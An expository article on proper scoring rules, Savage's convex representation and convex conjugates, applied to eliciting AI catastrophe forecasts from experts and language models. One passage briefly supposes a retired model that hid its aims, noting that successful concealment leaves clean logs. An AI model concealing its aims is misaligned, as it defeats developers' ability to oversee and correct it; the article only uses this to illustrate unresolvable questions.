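# Proper scoring rules, Savage's representation and the elicitation of AI risk estimates that cannot be checked

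## What a probability of AI catastrophe claims, and why it is hard to check

A proper scoring rule is a formula for paying a forecaster based on the probability she states and what then happens, designed so that she expects to earn the most by stating the probability she actually holds. Glenn Brier proposed the best-known such rule in 1950 for weather forecasts, and the statistician Leonard Savage later showed that every proper scoring rule comes from a convex function. Companies, governments and research institutes now want to know how likely artificial intelligence is to kill a large part of humanity, which is much harder to forecast than rain. They have to rely mostly on the judgement of people, and lately of language models, and they want some assurance that these judgements are sincere and useful. A scoring rule can help with that once the outcome is known, but it is not obvious what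 to base the payment on when the catastrophe may come in 2050 or never.

A probability of AI catastrophe is subjective, meaning that it is a degree of belief written as a number between 0 and 1. Someone who gives an event 10% claims to be as confident of it as of drawing the one red ball from an urn of ten. The event need not be repeatable, so there may be only one outcome to check the number against, and a single outcome is very weak evidence of whether the number was a good one. Suppose one forecaster gives 10% to a catastrophe within ten years, another gives 1%, and the ten years pass safely. The first forecaster had put 90% on a safe decade and the second 99%. Someone who began with no preference between them should now favour the second by only about 52 to 48.

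### Paying for a belief

Write S(q, y) for the payment to a forecaster who reported probability q, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Take a forecaster who believes 10%, and an employer who offers her $100 less one dollar for every percentage point by which her report misses the outcome:

S(q, y) = 100 × (1 − |y − q|)

If she reports her 10%, she receives $10 if the event happens and $90 if it doesn't, so she expects 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 90 = $82. If she reports 0%, she receives nothing if it happens and $100 if it doesn't, so she expects $90, which is $8 more. Anyone who believes the probability is below 50% does best to report 0%, and anyone who believes it is above 50% does best to report 100%.

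*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) has the same payment in a weather example: a forecaster called Skylar receives a score equal to the probability she gave to whatever weather arrives, and so has a reason to announce certain sunshine. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) likewise picks absolute error as its example of an improper rule, and the repair it describes is to square the error:

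S(q, y) = 100 × (1 − (y − q)²)

Now a report of 10% pays $19 or $99, for an expected $91. A report of 0 pays nothing or $100, for an expected $90. A report of 20% also has an expected payment of $90. The expected loss from reporting q while believing p, called regret, is 100 × (q − p)² dollars here, which is zero only when q equals p.

Squaring matters because it makes the gain and loss from lowering her report depend on how low the report already is. Under absolute error, each point she takes off costs her a dollar if the event happens and gains her a dollar if it does not. She thinks the second case is nine times as likely, so she keeps lowering her report until it reaches zero. Under squared error, taking one more point off a report of 10% gains her about 20 cents if the event does not happen and costs her about $1.80 if it does. The loss is nine times the gain, which matches the nine-to-one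 odds she puts against the event, so she has no reason to go below 10%.

In general a rule is proper if, for every belief p and every report q,

p·S(p, 1) + (1 − p)·S(p, 0) ≥ p·S(q, 1) + (1 − p)·S(q, 0)

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when q = p. (*Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) sets this up as a game against Nature in which S is a penalty, so that its inequality runs the other way. The content is the same.) The word "strictly" carries a good deal of weight. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives the case of a score that depends only on whether the forecast fell on the right side of 50%. This is proper, but someone who believes 10% does equally well by saying 1% or 49%. More extreme still, a fixed payment of zero counts as proper on the usual definition, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* points out, and so does any other flat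 fee. A flat fee gives the forecaster no reason to lie and no reason to tell the truth either.

All of this supposes that the forecaster cares about her expected payment and nothing else, and that the payment arrives.

### Honest is not the same as calibrated

A forecaster is honest if she reports what she believes. She is calibrated if her stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about one in ten of the events to which she gives a 10% chance happens. A forecaster can have either quality without the other. Someone who sincerely reports a 10% chance that each new AI model will cause a serious accident, when only one release in a thousand does, is honest but badly calibrated. A weather forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated over the year, but she is not honest when she sees a storm coming and still announces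 30%.

A proper rule rewards honesty directly, because a forecaster expects the highest payment from reporting what she believes, however foolish the belief. It improves calibration only indirectly, through effort and feedback. Under the squared rule, an honest forecaster at 10% expects $91. Suppose she thinks a week of reading would move her estimate to either 0 or 20%, with equal chances. She would then expect either $100 or $84, an average of $92, so the reading would raise her expected payment by one dollar. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* credits proper rules with enforcing "honest and careful forecasts", which is fair as long as the extra payment is enough to make up for the effort. Feedback can also improve calibration. A forecaster who sees that a third of her 10% events happened will give a higher probability next time, but for that she needs a fair number of events and has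 to learn how they turned out.

This limitation matters for anyone collecting estimates of AI risk. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI causes a catastrophe on this scale at 10% to 20%. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he also told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". There is no reason to doubt that he means both statements, so paying him to be sincere would add nothing.

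### Which AI questions get an answer

Some questions about AI safety resolve within months or a few years, on a public record. Many examples come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a roughly monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* summarises the ninth wave, which included a question on the cybercrime losses that the FBI will report and another on when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave even odds of such a restriction by 2030. These questions still need careful wording. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute ruled that this did not count, because the company had already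 released the models. The institute could still settle the matter by applying a rule to a known fact, so a forecaster could have been paid.

Other questions resolve late, or in circumstances that leave nobody to pay. A forecast for 2100 will outlive most of the people who make it. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the field as one of "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes", and consider ordinary forecasting tournaments a poor fit for it. Human extinction presents a further difficulty. If the forecaster who believes 10% is paid under the squared rule for a forecast of extinction, she collects nothing if it happens, whatever she reported. Her expected payment from reporting q is then 0.9 × 100 × (1 − q²), which is highest at q = 0. The rule is still strictly proper on paper, but in practice it rewards rounding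 down to zero, just as absolute error did. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave survivors who could in principle pay the forecasters, though this would probably not be a priority.

Finally, some questions never resolve. If a company installs a filter against requests for help with biological weapons and no attack follows, nobody can observe whether one would have followed without the filter. Or suppose a developer retires a model and someone asks whether it had concealed aims. A confession in the logs might show that it did, but a clean record would leave the question open, because successful concealment also produces a clean record.

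Conditional forecasts have the same problem in a milder form. In the ninth wave, the institute asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and again if it is rapid. The median expert answered 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 for slow progress, and 1%, 5% and 10% for rapid progress. At most one of these scenarios will happen, so at most one set of answers can be checked against events. A policymaker deciding whether to slow AI progress would most like to know the ratio between the two sets, which is fivefold for 2050 and 2100, but checking it would require outcomes from both scenarios.

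### The estimates of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute has been asking about risks on this scale since at least 2022, when a tournament put such questions to subject experts and to superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of high accuracy (*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*). Its current figures come from LEAP, whose ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, and from the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), in which language models do the forecasting. At its launch, the AIRO ensemble consisted of GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, and the headline number is the unweighted median of their forecasts (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). Every week, each model runs its own web searches and submits its probabilities with a short rationale (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026).

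A different kind of estimate became public in the same week as the AIRO launch. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, agreed and gave a numerical estimate.

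| Who, and when | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP, median expert, May–June 2026 | Catastrophe directly caused by AI that, within five years, kills over a tenth of those living when the five years began | 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050, 5% by 2100 |
| AIRO, median of four language models, 10 September 2026 | Catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, with AI as the proximate cause | 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050, 12.3% by 2100 |
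| Evan Hubinger, 8 September 2026 | AI kills all humans | More than 10% within the next decade |

The experts' and models' estimates are similar for 2030 but differ considerably for later years. For 2050, the four models' estimates range from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), and only Opus 5's is below the median human expert's.

Hubinger's event is narrower than the one LEAP asked about, so the difference in definition can't explain Hubinger's higher number. If AI kills everyone by 2036, it has also killed more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, so anyone who gives the first event more than 10% must give the second at least as much. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* calls a forecast that breaks this constraint incoherent, and shows that under any proper rule some coherent forecast would score better in every possible outcome. Hubinger's probability for LEAP's event is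 therefore more than five times the median expert's for 2050, which is a genuine disagreement about the world. The disagreement also concerns future systems. In the fuller statement printed in Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, Hubinger called the risk from present models low and located the danger in superintelligence that arises from AI improving itself.

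Elsewhere, differing definitions do account for much of the confusion. "p(doom)", the usual shorthand for these estimates, means extinction to some people and the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control to others, as Scribner notes. Sources also differ on what the well-known 25% estimate from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refers to. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives it as the chance that things go "really, really badly", while the Forecasting Research Institute gives it as the chance of human extinction within the next few decades. Only the second claim could ever be clearly settled. The threshold for harm matters just as much. When the institute asked the ninth-wave experts about an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, their median estimate was 62%, compared with 2% for the larger catastrophe.

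Statements without a number are even harder to use. Coxon gave no number, and neither did Samuel Marks, who leads scalable oversight at Anthropic and wrote that extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" could come in the next few years. "Could" is compatible with both 0.3% and 30%. Axios wrote that the warnings were impossible to validate. Even Hubinger's figure may not be a literal probability, since according to Axios, "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside an AI laboratory. A scoring rule would have to score it as a plain probability anyway.

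Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that LEAP pays experts $166.67 and superforecasters $83.33 for each survey they complete, whatever they answer. It also awards accuracy prizes, which the organisers compute with scoring rules once a question has resolved, either from outside data or from data that LEAP itself generates. Outside data on whether a catastrophe happened by 2050 will not be complete before 2050 unless the catastrophe comes first. For that answer, the flat fee is the only money an expert can count on. A flat fee is proper but not strictly proper, because an honest answer earns no more than any other.

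The language models in AIRO receive no payment. The institute argues that their numbers deserve to be taken seriously because a model matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark in July 2026, but that is evidence of accuracy only on questions whose answers can be checked. Hubinger's estimate appeared in a social media post. It was not scored, and other interests were at stake. Axios observed that Anthropic was weeks away from a share offering that could value it at $2 trillion, and that many readers took the post for a blunder or marketing. Of the figures in the table, only the two for 2030 could be rewarded within the next five years by an ordinary prize paid according to what happens.

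## How a convex function produces a proper scoring rule

Even when questions resolve in time, an organiser has to choose a formula, and the squared rule is only one of infinitely many that are strictly proper. Savage's representation describes them all. It starts from a convex function, one whose graph never rises above the line segment joining any two of its points, and uses the tangents to that graph to set the payments.

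Under the squared rule, a report of 10% pays $99 if the event doesn't happen and $19 if it does, so a forecaster who believes the event has probability p expects 99 − 80p dollars from that report. Plotted against p, this expected payment is a straight line that falls from 99 at p = 0 to 19 at p = 1. Every other report has its own line, such as 96 − 60p for a report of 20%. The forecaster expects to earn the most by choosing the report whose line is highest at p.

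The upper edge of all these lines is the curve 100 × (1 − p + p²). The line for 10% touches the curve at 10% and runs below it everywhere else. The same is true of every other report, so the honest report is the only best one for each belief. Under absolute error, the lines all cross at $50 at a belief of 50%, and their upper edge is a V formed by the lines for reports of 0% and 100%. The line for 10% is below the left arm of the V at every belief under 50%, so someone who believes 10% expects to earn more by reporting 0%.

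### The theorem and its proof

Write G(p) for the expected score of an honest forecaster who believes p. This function is the generator of the rule, and for a proper rule it is the upper edge in the picture. Savage's representation recovers both payments from it:

S(q, 1) = G(q) + (1 − q)·G'(q)

S(q, 0) = G(q) − q·G'(q)

Here G'(q) is the slope of G at q. A scoring rule is proper if and only if it has this form for some convex G, and strictly proper if and only if G is strictly convex, meaning its graph has no straight segments. The standard modern form of the theorem comes from *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005; journal version 2007).

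In the picture, the report q determines a tangent to G that touches the curve at height G(q). The tangent's height at the right edge is the payment if the event happens, and its height at the left edge is the payment if it does not.

To see why such a rule makes honesty the best choice, take a forecaster who believes p and reports q. Substituting the two formulas into her expected score gives

p·S(q, 1) + (1 − p)·S(q, 0) = G(q) + (p − q)·G'(q)

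because p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q is just p − q. The right-hand side is the height, above p, of the tangent drawn at q. An honest report would earn her G(p), the height of the curve itself. So she can't gain by lying as long as a tangent to a convex function never rises above it. Convexity guarantees this. The curve lies on or below the chord from q to p, so for any fraction t between 0 and 1,

G(q + t(p − q)) ≤ G(q) + t·(G(p) − G(q))

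If we subtract G(q) from both sides, divide by t and let t shrink towards zero, we get (p − q)·G'(q) ≤ G(p) − G(q), as required. If G is strictly convex, the tangent touches the curve only at q. If it touched at a second point, the chord between the two points would lie along the tangent. Strict convexity would then put the curve below the tangent halfway between them, which contradicts the inequality.

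Conversely, any proper rule produces a convex function G, where G(p) is the expected score from honestly reporting the belief p. For each fixed report, the expected score is a straight line in p. Because the rule is proper, no line is higher at p than the one for the honest report, so G(p) is the maximum of all the lines at p. A maximum of straight lines is always convex. If p lies between a and b, the height of the highest line at p is a weighted average of that line's heights at a and b. G is at least as high as that line at both a and b, so G(p) is at most the same weighted average of G(a) and G(b), which is the definition of convexity.

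The line for report q touches G at q and never rises above it, so it is a tangent, with slope S(q, 1) − S(q, 0). Evaluating the line at probabilities 0 and 1 recovers the two formulas. If the rule is strictly proper, the line for report p is strictly below G at both a and b, so the inequality is strict.

The only feature of forecasting this argument uses is that the expected score is linear in what the forecaster privately knows. In *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, Frongillo and Kash (2012) use this to treat scoring rules and auctions as one problem. Roger Myerson's 1981 result on when bidders have reason to reveal their true valuations is the same theorem, with the bidder's surplus in place of G. Economists and statisticians had developed the two literatures largely separately.

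### What the theorem implies for payments

In the first section, a forecaster who lowered a report of 10% under the squared rule risked nine dollars for every dollar she stood to gain. The same ratio holds under every smooth proper rule. Differentiating the two formulas shows that a small increase in the report raises the payment at a rate of (1 − q)·G''(q) if the event happens and lowers it at a rate of q·G''(q) if it does not, where G'' is the second derivative. The ratio of the two rates is (1 − q) to q, the odds against the event, for every generator.

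An organiser therefore cannot set the two payments independently. *A Simple Integral Representation of Single-Event Scoring Rules* (Pruss, 2026) gives a formula that computes S(q, 0) from S(q, 1) without using derivatives. For reports below 100%, the answer is unique except for an added constant. If the event is human extinction, the forecaster collects nothing after it happens, whatever she reported, so S(q, 1) is zero for every q. For the rule to be proper, S(q, 0) must then also be the same for every report below 100%. The squared rule failed in this situation in the first section, and no other formula would have done better, because the only proper payment left is a flat fee.

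Convexity also means that a forecaster who reports honestly under a proper rule never expects to lose by learning more. In the first section, a week of reading that would move a forecaster from 10% to either 0% or 20% raised her expected payment from $91 to $92. The $91 is G(0.1), a point on the curve, and the $92 is the midpoint of the chord above it. The expected payment can't fall because a chord of a convex function is never below the curve.

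The organiser chooses how much the expert expects to gain. In *Proper scoring rules with arbitrary value functions*, Fang, Stinchcombe and Whinston (2010) wanted to use this freedom to influence when experts do research. If G(p) equals the value to an employer of the opinion of an expert who believes p, the expert has reason to produce a report only if it is worth more to the employer than it costs her to produce.

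### The Brier and logarithmic rules

The generator G(p) = p² − p gives the squared rule. Its slope is 2p − 1, so

S(q, 1) = q² − q + (1 − q)(2q − 1) = −(1 − q)²

S(q, 0) = q² − q − q(2q − 1) = −q²

Both cases fit in one expression, −(y − q)², which is the Brier rule. The dollar version used so far is 100 times this plus a fee of $100. *The geometry of proper scoring rules* calls two decision problems equivalent when one can be turned into the other by multiplying the payoffs by a positive constant and adding a payment that depends only on the outcome, since neither change affects which report is best. For example, the generator p² gives the Brier rule plus a bonus of 1 whenever the event happens.

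For the logarithmic rule, take G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), where ln is the natural logarithm. The slope is ln p − ln(1 − p), the logarithm of the odds. Substituting this into the two formulas makes most of the terms cancel:

S(q, 1) = ln q

S(q, 0) = ln(1 − q)

The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred. Scores are zero or negative, so an organiser who pays money would add a fee to them.

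| Report | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not happen | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, event does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.9801 | −0.0001 | −4.605 | −0.010 |
| 10% | −0.8100 | −0.0100 | −2.303 | −0.105 |
| 50% | −0.2500 | −0.2500 | −0.693 | −0.693 |

The two rules have different units, so losses can be compared only within a rule. Someone who reported 1% instead of 10% for an event that then happens loses about a fifth more under the Brier rule and twice as much under the logarithmic rule. Lowering the report further to 0.1% would add another 2.303 to the loss under the logarithmic rule but only 0.018 under the Brier rule, where the loss never exceeds 1.

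Textbooks usually mention a third rule, the spherical rule, which Fang and colleagues credit to Roby (1965). Its score is the probability given to what happened, divided by √(q² + (1 − q)²). Its generator is √(p² + (1 − p)²), the distance from the origin to the point (p, 1 − p).

### What a misreport costs

The proof also gives the price of a lie. A forecaster who believes p and reports q expects the height of the tangent instead of the height of the curve, so her regret is the gap between them:

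G(p) − G(q) − (p − q)·G'(q)

Mathematicians call this gap the Bregman divergence of G. For the Brier generator, it simplifies to (p − q)². For the logarithmic generator it becomes

p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

which is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, that statisticians and information theorists use to measure how far one probability distribution is from another.

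Suppose a forecaster believes 10% and reports 1%. Her regret is 0.0081 under the Brier rule, or 81 cents in the dollar version, and 0.144 under the logarithmic rule. If she believes 1% and reports 10%, her regret is again 0.0081 under the Brier rule but only 0.071 under the logarithmic rule. So between these two numbers, the logarithmic rule gives about twice as much regret for understating the risk as for overstating it. As Gneiting and Raftery note, Savage showed that regret that is the same in both directions must be proportional to (p − q)². The Brier rule is therefore the only rule for yes-or-no events with this symmetry, apart from changes of scale and added payments that depend only on the outcome.

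The same formula applies to honest mistakes. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* points out that if p is the true probability and the forecaster sincerely believes q, the divergence is the average amount her error takes off her score. The forecaster in the first section who expected a serious accident from one AI release in ten, when the true rate was one in a thousand, would lose 0.0098 per release under the Brier rule, or about 98 cents in the dollar version. A forecaster who knew the true rate but reported one in ten would lose the same amount, since a score depends only on reports and outcomes.

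For a small misreport, regret is approximately ½G''(q)(p − q)². The curvature of the generator therefore determines how much expected score a forecaster loses by misreporting slightly at each probability, so it is the main choice in picking a rule.

### More than two outcomes

Many questions about AI have more than two answers. A forecaster might divide the future into a catastrophe by 2030, a catastrophe between 2030 and 2050, and no catastrophe by 2050. Her report q is then a list of probabilities that add up to 1, and G is a convex function of the whole list. The slope becomes a list as well, with one number for each outcome. A list G'(q) is a subgradient of G at q if, for every other list of probabilities p,

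G(p) ≥ G(q) + Σⱼ (pⱼ − qⱼ)·G'ⱼ(q)

This is the statement that a flat surface touching G at q never rises above it. The payment when outcome i occurs is

S(q, i) = G(q) − Σⱼ qⱼ·G'ⱼ(q) + G'ᵢ(q)

which is the height of that flat surface at the corner where outcome i has probability 1. Averaging these payments over the forecaster's beliefs p gives the right-hand side of the inequality, and the proof goes through as before.

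A forecaster who shares the median LEAP expert's figures of 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 assigns 0.3% to the event happening by 2030, 1.7% to it happening between 2030 and 2050, and 98% to it not happening by 2050. If it does not happen by 2050, her logarithmic score is ln 0.98, or −0.020. A colleague who reported 1%, 1% and 98% would receive the same score. The many-outcome Brier rule is −Σⱼ(yⱼ − qⱼ)², where yⱼ is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. It gives the first forecaster −0.0007 and her colleague −0.0006, because the colleague spread the remaining 2% more evenly. With three or more outcomes, the logarithmic rule is the only proper rule whose score depends solely on the probability given to the outcome that occurred, apart from a change of scale or an added constant. The choice between the rules therefore depends partly on whether a forecaster's score should reflect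 how she distributed probability among the outcomes that did not occur.

The many-outcome Brier rule adds up the squared errors for all the outcomes, so for a yes-or-no event it produces twice the figures in the table above. Anyone comparing Brier scores from two sources needs to know which version each one uses.

The theorem also covers quantities, such as the cybercrime losses that LEAP asks about, for which forecasters report a whole probability distribution. The usual rule for these is the continuous ranked probability score. For every possible threshold, it takes the Brier score of the forecast that the quantity will be at or below that threshold, and it adds up the results. Gneiting and Raftery show that it is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean. Fang and colleagues describe a weaker rule that compares the outcome only with the mean of the reported distribution. It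 is proper but not strictly proper, because a forecaster can report any distribution with the right mean and get the same expected score.

### Corners, straight stretches and certainty

A convex function can have a corner, where its graph has no single tangent. Many lines touch the graph there without rising above it, and the slope of each is a subgradient. Whoever designs the scoring rule has to choose one of these slopes in advance.

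The V that appeared under absolute error, 100 times the larger of p and 1 − p, is an example. It is convex, and used as a generator it gives the rule from the first section whose payments depend only on which side of 50% the report is on. Here the rule pays $100 for the right side and nothing for the wrong one. A forecaster who believes 10% expects $90 from reporting 10% under this rule, the same as she would expect from exaggerating to 0% under absolute error. The rule is not strictly proper because every report below 50% has the same tangent and so earns the same payments.

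The straight arms on either side of the corner cause this, not the corner itself. The generator p² + |p − ½| has a corner at 50% but no straight stretch, and its rule is strictly proper. The corner only makes the payments jump as the report passes 50%. *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals* (Waggoner, 2021) proves that, for any finite number of outcomes, a strictly convex generator gives a strictly proper rule whichever slopes one picks at its corners, and a generator with a straight stretch never does. Experts had probably assumed this already, but Waggoner knew of no earlier formal proof that covered infinite scores.

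Infinite scores arise at probabilities of 0 and 1. The generator of the logarithmic rule is finite at both ends, but its slope becomes infinite there. A forecaster who reports 0% therefore receives minus infinity if the event happens, so anyone who gives the event any chance should avoid that report. Gneiting and Raftery allow a score of minus infinity only when the forecaster gave probability zero to what happened, and they never allow plus infinity. Waggoner explains that if a report could earn an infinite reward for some outcome, everyone who thought that outcome possible would make that report, whatever else they believed.

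No organiser can collect an infinite loss, so using the logarithmic rule with money requires a lowest permitted report. Suppose that minimum is 0.1%. The median LEAP answer for a catastrophe by 2030 under slow AI progress was 0.08%. Someone who believes that figure does best to report 0.1%, and so does someone who believes the probability is one in a million, so the organiser cannot tell them apart.

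### The history of the theorem

The practical problem came from meteorology. Border writes in *Convexity and incentive design* that W. E. Cooke began attaching rough probabilities to weather forecasts in Western Australia in 1905. An American forecaster, E. B. Garriott, objected that the public wanted forecasts "expressed concisely and in unequivocal terms". Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the squared rule in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), where he remarked that the checking of forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century. Writers usually credit Brier with the first strictly proper rule, though Border finds his argument hard to follow. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic rule in 1952.

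The general theorem appeared in 1956, in a two-page paper by John McCarthy, the computer scientist who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" the year before. McCarthy (1981) recalled in a letter to the economist Martin Shubik that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had placed the paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In the paper, McCarthy asserted that any convex function of the probabilities would produce a proper scoring rule, but he left out the proof. For functions with corners, he said only that "the derivative has to be taken in a suitable generalized sense".

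Proofs appeared in 1971, when Arlo Hendrickson and Robert Buehler proved a version that covers continuous quantities and Savage published "Elicitation of Personal Probabilities and Expectations". Sono (2006), in *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*, notes that Savage's article came out in December, a month after his sudden death, and followed at least ten years of discussion with the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti. Nine of its ten sections are mathematical, and the last collects fourteen "practical sidelights". Savage called one statement of the representation "figurative". He excluded the logarithmic rule because of its infinite scores, and later authors had to add it back. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits Gneiting and Raftery with completing the characterisation, and many authors now name the theorem after both McCarthy and Savage.

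In decision theory, "Savage's theorem" usually means a different result, from *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In that book, Savage listed axioms for preferences between actions with uncertain consequences. Anyone who obeys them chooses as if she had a probability for every event and a utility for every consequence, and maximised expected utility. According to *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, the mainstream accepted this theory so quickly that Savage hardly had to defend it. The 1954 theorem derives the existence of a probability from a person's choices, whereas the 1971 theorem assumes she has one and identifies the payments that give her a reason to reveal it.

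In Savage's 1954 theorem the forecaster maximises expected utility, but in his 1971 theorem she maximises her expected score. These goals lead to the same behaviour only if her utility rises in proportion to the payment. Fang and colleagues give the standard correction, which is to pay the sum of money whose utility equals the score. To do that, the organiser has to know the forecaster's utility function.

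## The convex conjugate: a scoring rule as a priced menu of bets

Two numbers determine the tangent for each report: the payment if the event does not happen, and the slope, which is how much more or less the forecaster receives if it does. A proper scoring rule is therefore a menu of bets. In each bet, the forecaster takes some number of contracts that each pay 1 if the event happens, and pays a fixed total price for them whether or not it does. The bet she picks reveals her belief, and the convex conjugate of the generator gives the price.

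For someone collecting estimates of AI risk, this form is mainly useful for showing which substitutes for a missing outcome still give a forecaster a reason to be honest.

### The price of a stake

Call the slope x = G'(q) the stake. Savage's two formulas differ by exactly x, so a single expression covers both:

S(q, y) = x·y − (q·x − G(q))

The bracket is the price. It seems to depend on the report as well as the stake, but the stake alone determines it. Because the tangent at q never rises above G, we have G(p) ≥ G(q) + (p − q)·x for every p, which rearranges to

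p·x − G(p) ≤ q·x − G(q)

So the bracket is the largest value that p·x − G(p) can take. That largest value, as a function of x, is the convex conjugate of G:

G*(x) = the maximum of p·x − G(p) over all p from 0 to 1

and the scoring rule becomes

S(q, y) = x·y − G*(x)

If x is negative, the forecaster sells contracts instead of buying them, and owes 1 on each if the event happens.

For the Brier rule, the generator is p² − p and the stake is x = 2p − 1, so p = (x + 1)/2. Substituting this into p·x − G(p), which equals p(x + 1) − p², gives

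G*(x) = (x + 1)²/4, for x between −1 and 1

For the logarithmic rule, the stake is the logarithm of the odds, so p = eˣ/(1 + eˣ). Most of the terms in p·x − G(p) cancel and leave −ln(1 − p), which is

G*(x) = ln(1 + eˣ)

A forecaster who believes an event has a 10% chance of happening has a Brier stake of 2 × 0.1 − 1 = −0.8, at a price of 0.2²/4 = 0.01. If the event does not happen, she pays only the price and scores −0.01. If it happens, she also owes 0.8 on the contracts she sold and scores −0.81. These match the Brier scores found earlier for a 10% report.

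She pays even though she is selling because this menu charges 0.25 even for a stake of zero, which is the bet that goes with a report of 50%. In the dollar version, with its $100 fee, a report of 50% pays $75 whatever happens. A report of 10% amounts to starting from that $75 and selling 80 contracts of $1 each for a total of $24, which raises her payment to $99 if the event does not happen. The first contract sells for about 50 cents, each further one sells for half a cent less, and the eightieth sells for about 10 cents. She expects each contract to cost her 10 cents, so she stops there. She expects to pay out $8 of the $24 and keep $16, which brings her expected payment to $91, as before.

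Absolute error, the improper rule from the first section, has the same form with different prices. A report of 50% pays $50 either way, and every contract sells for 50 cents, however many the forecaster has already sold. A forecaster who expects to pay out an average of 10 cents per contract then sells all 100 that the rule allows, which means reporting 0%. A bookmaker who quotes one price for any quantity learns only whether the customer values the contract above or below that price, and he has to change the price as she trades to learn more.

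### Turning beliefs into stakes and back

The slope of G at a belief is the corresponding stake, and the slope of G* at that stake is the original belief. Suppose a report q has stake x. By the definition of the conjugate, G*(z) ≥ q·z − G(q) for every stake z, with equality at z = x. The line q·z − G(q) therefore touches the graph of G* at x and never rises above it, so its slope, q, is also the slope of G* there. This slope is (x + 1)/2 for the Brier rule and eˣ/(1 + eˣ) for the logarithmic rule, the same formulas for p as in the derivations above.

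| Belief | Brier stake | Brier price | Logarithmic stake | Logarithmic price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.98 | 0.0001 | −4.595 | 0.010 |
| 10% | −0.80 | 0.01 | −2.197 | 0.105 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.81 | 2.197 | 2.303 |

The slope of G* is the price of the next small fraction of a contract. A forecaster expects to gain by buying while that price is below her probability and by selling while it is above, so she stops when the two are equal.

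An organiser can therefore ask for a probability and work out the bet, or offer the bets and work out the probability. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, credits Savage's 1971 article with the observation that answering a scoring rule is equivalent to choosing a quantity from a schedule of offers. A convex price list G* is enough to define a proper rule without starting from a generator G, because taking the conjugate twice gives back the original function, under weak conditions that Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan (2013) mention in *Efficient Market Making via Convex Optimization, and a Connection to Online Learning*. G(p) is then the maximum of p·x − G*(x) over all stakes x, which is the expected score from the best bet on the menu.

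A straight stretch in G becomes a corner in G*, because many beliefs lead to the same stake. A corner in G becomes a straight stretch in G*, because one belief is compatible with a range of stakes, and the price per contract is constant across that range. A limit on reports also becomes a limit on bets. The logarithmic menu has no largest stake, and a forecaster who believes the probability is one in a million would sell almost 14 contracts. An organiser who pays in real money might set a lowest permitted report of 0.1%, which is the same as refusing to buy more than 6.9 contracts from anyone.

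Auctions and other truthful mechanisms also amount to menus, and the same theorem covers them and scoring rules. A buyer who values a good at v per unit and can buy any quantity x for a total price t(x) gains v·x − t(x). A forecaster's expected score has the same form, with the belief in place of v and G* in place of t. Frongillo and Kash note that the slope of the buyer's surplus is the quantity she receives, just as the slope of G is the number of contracts a forecaster takes. A shopkeeper who sells one item at one posted price is like the bookmaker with a single price, because the shopkeeper learns only whether a customer values the item at more than that price.

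### Several outcomes

With more than two outcomes, the menu has a separate contract for each, and a bet is a list of stakes. The price is

G*(x) = the maximum of Σⱼ pⱼ·xⱼ − G(p) over all lists of probabilities p

and the score if outcome i occurs is xᵢ − G*(x). For the logarithmic rule, the price is ln(Σⱼ e^xⱼ). One contract of every kind pays exactly 1 whatever happens, and it also costs exactly 1, so adding the same number to every stake leaves the score unchanged. The yes-or-no formula ln(1 + eˣ) is the case in which the stake on "no" is zero.

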